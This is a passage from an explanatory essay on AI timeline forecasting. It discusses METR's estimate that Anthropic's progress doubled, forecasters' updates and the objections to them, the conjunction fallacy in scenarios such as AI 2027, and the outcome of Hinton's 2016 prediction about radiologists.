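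Chang and colleagues found that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6 to 11% better than the control group's, roughly the difference between 0.25 and 0.23. That is a good improvement for an hour's work. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a later randomised test in which about 30 minutes of training gave forecasters an advantage of 0.56 standard deviations. Those who saw an animated version of the lessons did better than those who saw a static one.

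Chang and colleagues could not tell which part of their training had helped, but forecasters' written explanations provide some evidence about comparison classes. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 explanations from the same tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning, including deriving a base rate from past cases. The combined score correlated with a forecaster's accuracy at 0.51 and was better at detecting weak forecasters than at picking out the best. They also cite an earlier study in which reasoning from comparison classes was among the best predictors of accuracy. These are only correlations, and people who bother to look up base rates may forecast well for other reasons.

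The tournament's questions stayed open for weeks or months and mostly concerned geopolitics, which has many past cases. It's less clear how much the training would help with AI. Superforecasters are good at this sort of reasoning, but in 2022 they badly underestimated AI progress.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two advisers both start at 50% on a yes-or-no question. Each sees a different piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, and each moves to 75%. Their average is 75%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would reach 90%, because independent likelihood ratios multiply, giving odds of 9 to 1. If both advisers had read the same document, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 75% would be right.

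People who forecast AI are usually closer to the second case. They rely on the same few measurements and read each other's posts, so ten forecasts of 2027 may contain little more information than two. The same applies to a single forecaster whose models all use one dataset. A useful check is to ask how many forecasts would change if one measurement turned out to be wrong.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

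From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic at the company's invitation. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, but METR accepts no payment for such work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

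| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

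METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI still could not contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

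METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not have reached METR's conclusion.

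A reader therefore has to judge how likely METR would have been to report a doubling if none had occurred. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration. A conclusion that surprises the people who reach it is somewhat stronger evidence than one they expected. Anthropic's own figures also supported METR's conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

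Evidence from outside the company is more mixed. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview came out, with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased models make that interpretation harder to believe. Two weeks after the assessment, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

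### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project released *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 on Anthropic's index to a baseline of 1 gives about the same figure, 1.72. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

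The update focuses on the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

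They supported the change with several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to test | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each index point | July or December 2027 |
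| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement of the five methods to within about a year and a half offers limited reassurance because nearly all of them depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If the index exaggerated recent progress, several of the dates would move later together. The staff reports are a separate measurement, and they give the latest date.

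The method in the last row is a form of Bayesian updating. The forecasters run their model many times with different inputs, discard the runs that don't match what happened, and look at what the rest predict. This treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and the 80% share was a guess. The method also keeps only a small, unusual set of runs. If the model gave this result less than a 4% chance because its structure is wrong, those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, made the predicted dates later.

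The project's earlier assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found measured progress slower than the scenario's, but Lifland and colleagues now judged the real world to be five months ahead of the scenario on the speed-up due to AI. Both could be true, because AI may be helping research more than the scenario assumed while revenue or benchmark scores lag behind it. A forecaster should use both measures, and not drop the earlier one because the newer one is more striking.

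### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than two times. A simplified version of her calculation goes like this:

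1. AI's abilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute half the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing, research has to go nine times as fast, because the square root of 9 is 3.
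3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra settles on about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. She found her estimate surprisingly close to the figure of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls. If AI's help keeps growing as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

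Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but on 22 November he explained why he had changed his mind, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments, because a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, doubling that compute halves the speed-up that researchers need, from 9 to 4.5. Using another model, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that such a doubling would raise overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI.

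This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, but a weaker one to the doubling itself, which METR measured from results. It also matters for the future, because a company can't keep doubling its computing above trend for long, whereas better AI can be copied at once.

Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. The twelvefold figure came from polls in which staff responded with emoji. He calculates that even if AI made each researcher only seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This follows if a sevenfold speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers, since one forty-ninth is about 2%. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept that trade.

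When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by only 10–12%. This comparison understates the total benefit of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher, but does not accept that it is close to seven.

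Past evidence supports his distrust of self-reports. In an earlier METR experiment, which 3Blue1Brown quotes, software developers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, but took 19% longer with them. AI has improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' overestimate of the tools' benefit is still relevant. In May 2026, METR judged that a staff survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

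Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind had seemed to fall well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but its public models nearly caught up in the autumn. If progress depended mainly on help from powerful internal models, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli grants that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models. DeepMind may also have caught up by spending more or by adopting methods that others had found.

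### From AI research to everything else

METR measured progress at an AI company on tasks with clear answers. Forecasting AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything requires a further step, and Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence has no bearing on it. People who expect AGI to arrive late often think this step will be slow because data on other kinds of work is hard to collect. The AI Futures Model treats the step as one more problem for AI researchers to solve.

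The step from a superhuman AI researcher to expert-beating AI can change a forecast more than the METR result does. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 then requires about a 71% chance that the second milestone follows the first by the end of the year. Someone who accepts the same 70% but gives the second milestone only a 20% chance of following in time would put the chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 14%.

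### How far should one finding move a forecast?

Bayes' rule can show where these disagreements enter. Say that progress is "fast" if AI is already speeding it up by at least half, and that a forecaster gives this a 30% chance before reading METR's conclusions. She thinks such conclusions have a 0.4 chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. Her new probability is:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 63%

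Now suppose she thinks the measurement is noisy, so the same finding could easily have appeared even if "fast" were false. If she raises the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.25, her probability of "fast" becomes 41%. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. The finding makes "fast" more likely than not in the first case but not in the second, and the only difference is how likely the finding would be if "fast" were false.

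There are good reasons to choose a figure above 0.1. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their maximum scores, METR's result varies with the choice of analysis, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Index scores can also mislead, as they did in the spring. When Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's index score sharply, *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours. METR later measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which normally corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 12 to 19 hours. METR's tasks are unreliable at that length, but the gap is very large.

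The starting probability matters just as much. If someone had believed the 4% from Kokotajlo's model, evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would have raised it only to 14%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 24. Lifland and colleagues raised their probability well above 14%, so they must have considered the evidence extremely strong or never fully trusted the model. Not fully trusting the model is more sensible, and Muehlhauser's method allows for it. Suppose a forecaster had given 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a rougher alternative that put the chance of such a speed-up at 40%. Her combined forecast would have been 11%. If the speed-up is real, the alternative's weight then rises from 20% to 71%, because it had given the speed-up a higher probability.

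Such a large shift assumes that one of the two models is correct. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay describes research in which this assumption made standard Bayesian averaging perform worse than simpler methods, and allowing mixtures of models fixed the problem. After November, a forecaster would do better to keep some weight on both models than to adopt the one that happened to fit.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made only minor changes to his forecast. He had already made the major ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that many of the large updates corrected an earlier failure to update. But he worries that some people overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.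 He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

His reaction is consistent with someone else making a large update. Suppose a second forecaster also started at 30%, but had reached 55% by October because of what the companies had said. She already knew much of what METR found, so her likelihood ratio might be only 1.4, which would bring her to 63%, the same probability as the first forecaster. If she applied the full ratio of four, she would count the acceleration twice and reach 83%.

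Tadepalli's last complaint is that people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people posted that METR's results had made them feel physically ill. If a finding of twofold acceleration moves a forecaster's date earlier, a finding of 1.2-fold should have moved it later, and it is fair to ask whether it would have. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt have a good record on this, since in 2025 all three moved their dates later. The complaint applies better to readers who ignored that year's disappointing results and noticed only what happened in November.

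Forecasters can avoid reinterpreting evidence after they see it by deciding beforehand what a result would mean. After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe the figure. He defined it as a benefit equal to every technical employee working four hours in each hour, including in meetings, and thought it very unlikely to be true. Such a commitment doesn't settle whether the condition has been met, which Cotra and Tadepalli still disagree about.

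## Why do stories of imminent transformation persuade, and when do they mislead?

People usually form a view of AI's future by judging whether a story about it sounds right, rather than by working through likelihood ratios. Psychologists have found that people who judge this way can be persuaded by details that make the story less likely to come true.

### Detail and plausibility

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the suspension happens whenever both events happen. Yet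 the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

They named this error the *conjunction fallacy*. They found it again when the forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own, but a 0.36% chance when combined with a dramatic price rise. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for a California earthquake that would cause such a flood.

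The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to ask how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together.

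The two groups' answers were inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Forecasters who were asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, and 0.14% may have been too low. A detailed story can therefore help forecasters by alerting them to a possibility they missed. But someone who learns of a new route to an outcome should raise the probability of the outcome itself, and should not rate the story as more probable than the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce the error, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

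Picturing an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win–loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined outcome made no difference in either experiment, so the effect did not depend on finding reasons for it.

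Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. According to a chapter by Reynolds and co-authors, this made people think the event was more likely to happen to them and influenced whether they later complied with a request.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that explaining or imagining a possibility makes people more confident that it is true. He argues that they temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence, which leads them to neglect the alternatives. Someone who spends a year writing a scenario about AI does this for far longer than any student in an experiment, but it is unclear how much larger the effect would be.

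### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For the same reason, a project that many mishaps could delay tends to run late, even if each mishap is unlikely.

Sceptics can misuse this calculation, because the chance of a story is not the chance of its ending. If the ending needs only four of the ten steps, its chance is at least 0.9⁴, or 66%. There may also be other ways to reach it:

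chance of the outcome = chance of the story + (1 − chance of the story) × chance of the outcome if the story fails

If the story has a 35% chance of coming true, and the outcome would still have a 30% chance if it doesn't, the outcome's total probability is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.30, or about 55%.

The steps may also depend on each other. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argues that if AI fully automates coding within a year, this will have taken relatively little extra computing and few new methods, so the remaining steps to superintelligence will probably take less too. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has an 80% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is then 40%, not the 25% a critic would get by multiplying 50% by 50%.

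A delay can also happen in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour a plan's success, which takes a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways. The AI Futures Project used this reasoning to explain why its median dates were later than the date in *AI 2027*. Its *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will happen.

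The same method leaves out surprises of every kind. Lifland gives the example of a very dramatic event with a 3% chance each month, which probably won't happen in any given month but has about a 52% chance of happening within two years. He thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more such events, although critics could have called each one far-fetched.

### A most likely year

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes, month by month, how AI begins to automate AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, AI companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people stay in control. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

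The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the story "one of many possible futures", and later notes explain that the forecast becomes much less certain after 2026. The year in the title was the one its authors thought most likely, which is the *mode* of their forecast. The median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, and it can be later than the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and her median is in 2029.

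When the team began the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland says that moving the story's main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. Changing the dates in a long, connected plot takes much more work than revising a probability, which gives its author a practical reason to keep the old ones.

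Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a mostly friendly critic, put "Mode ≠ Median" near the top of MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, saying that as far as he knew, nobody involved expected events to move as fast as the story did. But many readers took the title as a prediction. Lifland says people focused on the date more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the name. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that their medians were later.

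The confusion grew when the team published a new model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) responds to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date. Others compared the old most likely year with a new median and treated the whole gap as a change of mind. Several also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from a version of the model using Lifland's inputs.

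Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Those are substantial delays, but measuring them from 2027 exaggerates them. The team accepts some of the blame, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It moved its dates earlier again during 2026, so anyone who had taken the January headlines as final would have been misled again.

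### Is it worth writing such a story?

The authors knew that every added detail made the story less likely. For example, they gave the AIs specific goals that they thought had only about a 10–20% chance of being right. Lifland says they tried to make the story as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen.

A forecast that almost nothing could contradict is of little use. Tversky and Kahneman offer some support for accepting a greater risk of error to make a forecast more specific. They point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be correct.

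AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that details also expose weak plans. While writing another scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. They realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and much of the technology for this did not exist. They added an urgent programme to develop it to the scenario, and changed their policy priorities as a result. Someone whose whole plan is to "win the race" with China would likewise have to describe what the winner does next.

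Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a version of the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not make the politics realistic. Their difficulty is useful evidence about how hard a long slowdown would be, though a small group of writers could easily have missed a route that others would see.

Some of the criticisms matter much more than others. Harms thought the authors focused too much on humanoid robots and were too quick to imagine a single leading company. Superhuman AI could arrive in 2027 even if he is right about both. The technology writer Steve Newman argued that one bottleneck in AI research could hold back the whole process. If he is right, the story's speed is wrong, and every later event depends on that speed.

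The story can also persuade readers for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. This added nothing to what the team knew about AI, but Lifland thinks it probably contributed a great deal to the project's success. The supporting research may also have made the story look better supported than it was. Lifland says the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning and only partly shaped the plot, but a reader could easily assume that the date came from the timelines model published with the story. That model was never strong support for the date, so the errors that titotal found in it don't refute the story.

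The AI Futures Project discusses several of these dangers. A scenario can't easily show which parts are uncertain, since it would be awkward to write that the government takes over AI development "with 38% probability". Writers can also become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. The project thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario, so it recommends writing many. It offered prizes for alternatives to *AI 2027*, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

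### Who believes it, and who pays for it

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about history and technological change, and that technical expertise therefore settles less than it seems to. Fisher and Severini use Müller and Bostrom's survey as an example. People who agree to answer questions about the date of AGI probably already take the idea seriously, so the survey may have made a shared assumption look like a scientific finding.

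The survey results give this objection only moderate support. Leaving out the AGI conference group would make Müller and Bostrom's date about a decade later. In Grace and colleagues' much larger survey, only one measured response bias clearly affected timing, and it made the date slightly too late. Neither comparison can correct for people choosing a career in AI because they already believed in its future.

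Forecasters also influence one another. In 2021 Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AI soon. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why he changed it that year, but he thinks it was partly because he had spent time around people with earlier dates. Moving toward their dates is reasonable if they have evidence he lacks. But if they moved their own dates because of people like him, the group can become more confident without learning anything new.

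People outside the field are even less likely to notice this. In May 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had called on the world to act. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, when experts disagreed about the danger and about whether AGI was coming at all.

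Forecasters' motives can also make their claims harder to judge. The investor Marc Andreessen has alleged that AI executives who warn of disaster want rules that would protect them from competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, trace enthusiasm for AGI to a political ideology. Campaigners also gain attention and donations if people believe there is little time left. Such motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that a forecast is wrong. AI companies benefit when investors expect rapid growth, yet their revenue did grow faster than most independent forecasters predicted.

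Expectations can also help bring about what people expect. Since the 1990s, sociologists such as Harro van Lente have studied how promises about a technology attract money and allies, and then become targets that researchers feel obliged to meet. Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed this work in 2006 under the name *sociology of expectations*. For example, the AI company Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion in 2025 without having made a product, so investors were paying for what they expected it to do.

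Governments and rival companies can respond in the same way. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do anything to build it first. Fisher and Severini point out that this belief creates pressure to race. If investors buy more chips because they expect AGI soon, AGI may arrive sooner. But their spending is not independent evidence that they have the date right. Money also can't remove every obstacle. For example, the chip industry kept publishing targets for faster processors after heat had stopped speeds from rising.

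### The story that hype always fades

The opposite story is just as easy to picture. Investors lose patience, share prices collapse, and AI becomes another technology that fell short of expectations. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a crash, a 50% chance that a crash would cut spending on AI for years, and a 50% chance that such a cut would stop AI from improving much. The whole story then has a 15% chance. Even if the crash were certain, the chance would be only 25%. The total chance of a stall is higher, because AI could also stall for other reasons.

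A crash shows that investors paid too much for a technology, but it doesn't show whether the technology works. In 2005, a few years after internet shares collapsed, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and estimated that it would level off at about 72%, though he described the estimate as only notional. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Curves that never level off can also fail. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Both men chose the shape of the curve first, and that choice largely determined their predictions.

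Excitement about a technology can fade because the technology fails or because people get used to it. People who say that hype always fades tend to apply the word "hype" to technologies that have already disappointed them. They seldom mention electricity or the internet, which also attracted extravagant promises. Even the "hype cycle" diagram from the consulting firm Gartner ends with the technology in productive use.

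Some sceptics have much better arguments. Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity halved about every 13 years, so each advance took more effort than the last. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that when nobody can define a good result, AI has to learn from what people do and so won't outperform them. AI's successes in mathematics don't refute him, because a computer can check a proof. His argument would be much weaker if AI became clearly better than people at management or design.

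A sceptical forecast also needs a date. The AI Futures Project could estimate that events were unfolding at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* because the story contained dated predictions. A forecast that the excitement will fade can't be proved wrong if it has no deadline. Diego Basch set a deadline for his scepticism by betting the project $100 at even odds that AI would not become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028.

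### Telling a useful scenario from a misleading one

Small changes to a question can greatly reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one:

| How they asked | Students who gave the higher figure to the combination |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
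| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A reader of *AI 2027* can try the same thing by imagining 100 futures that fit what people know today. The reader can estimate how many of them have superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and in how many of those China steals the leading company's model before that, as it does in the story. The second number can't be larger than the first. Possible futures are harder to count than men in a survey, so this may help less with AI than it did with heart attacks.

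A useful scenario gives the probability of its main outcome separately from the plot and identifies which steps the outcome requires. It also includes predictions that could fail early enough for readers to change their minds. *AI 2027* did very well on early predictions, but its title gave a year without a probability.

Alternative stories help too, if writers take them equally seriously. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures for testing policies. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also offers five, ranging from a new collapse in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. Readers who see several stories are less likely to mistake one for the forecast. But they may assume that each of the five has a 20% chance, although the GO-Science futures can overlap and the actual future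 may contain parts of several.

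## What has happened to plans that relied on a wrong date?

A forecast with a wrong date does harm only if someone acts on it. To blame the forecast for a bad plan, one has to show that the planner would have chosen differently without it, and that the choice looked poor on the evidence available then, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Few cases have good enough records to show that the forecast changed the plan. One of the best documented is a warning about training radiologists.

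### Stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers took an average of 130 days to fill a post. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota grew by 55%, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

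Some articles also cite a shortage of imaging technologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage at about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. But Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images, not the technologists who take them.

American hospitals ignored his advice and expanded their training programmes. The table combines the first-year and second-year starting places in diagnostic radiology in each year's national match between graduates and hospitals, using figures from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

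| Year | Places offered | Places filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 |

Medical students may have taken the prediction more seriously than hospitals did. In early 2020, Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 American medical schools. Ridley reports in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* that 17.7% ranked radiology first, while 21.4% would have done so if AI had not been a concern. The difference is roughly 17 students, or about one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked it first. This estimate assumes that students correctly guessed what they would have wanted without AI.

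Surveys elsewhere have had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* mentions a Canadian study in which many students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI, and a German one in which only a minority expected AI to replace radiologists. The software vendor RT Medical summarises a newer survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, in which only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their choice of specialty. Those who believed that AI would reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the field. This doesn't show that the belief put them off, because people who never wanted to be radiologists may be more willing to believe that the job is disappearing.

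National figures show no sign of a lasting move away from radiology. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, found that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton spoke. Every programme filled its places in 2018, compared with 88.3% of programmes in 2014, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018). Hinton did not cause the earlier slump, which began years before he spoke. *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?* reports that the share of American final-year students who preferred radiology fell from almost 7% in 2009 to 4.8% in 2013.

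That slump also weakens a claim about France. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* connects publicity about AI to radiology's fall there from the most attractive specialty in 2012 to seventh in 2017. But most of that period came before Hinton's remark, and American interest had recently dropped a long way for reasons other than AI.

AI probably did put some students off, but others took their places. *This year's radiology match was the most competitive since 2001* (Radiology Business, 2023) reports that more than one in six American final-year students who applied in 2023 did not get a place. When applicants outnumber places, discouraging a few changes who becomes a radiologist but hardly affects how many there are, so Hinton's words can't explain today's shortage. If hospitals had followed his advice to stop training radiologists for ten years, at roughly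 1,100 places a year, the country would now have about 11,000 fewer radiologists.

The number of applicants has fallen again, by 15.5% since 2023 according to APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. Nobody has established whether newer AI models contributed to the drop. About 2,000 people still applied for some 1,250 places.

### What went wrong in the radiology forecast

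Hinton has since said he meant only the analysis of images. He was partly right on that narrower claim. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on a test set of chest X-rays better than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most tools look for a single finding in a single type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they were not trained on.

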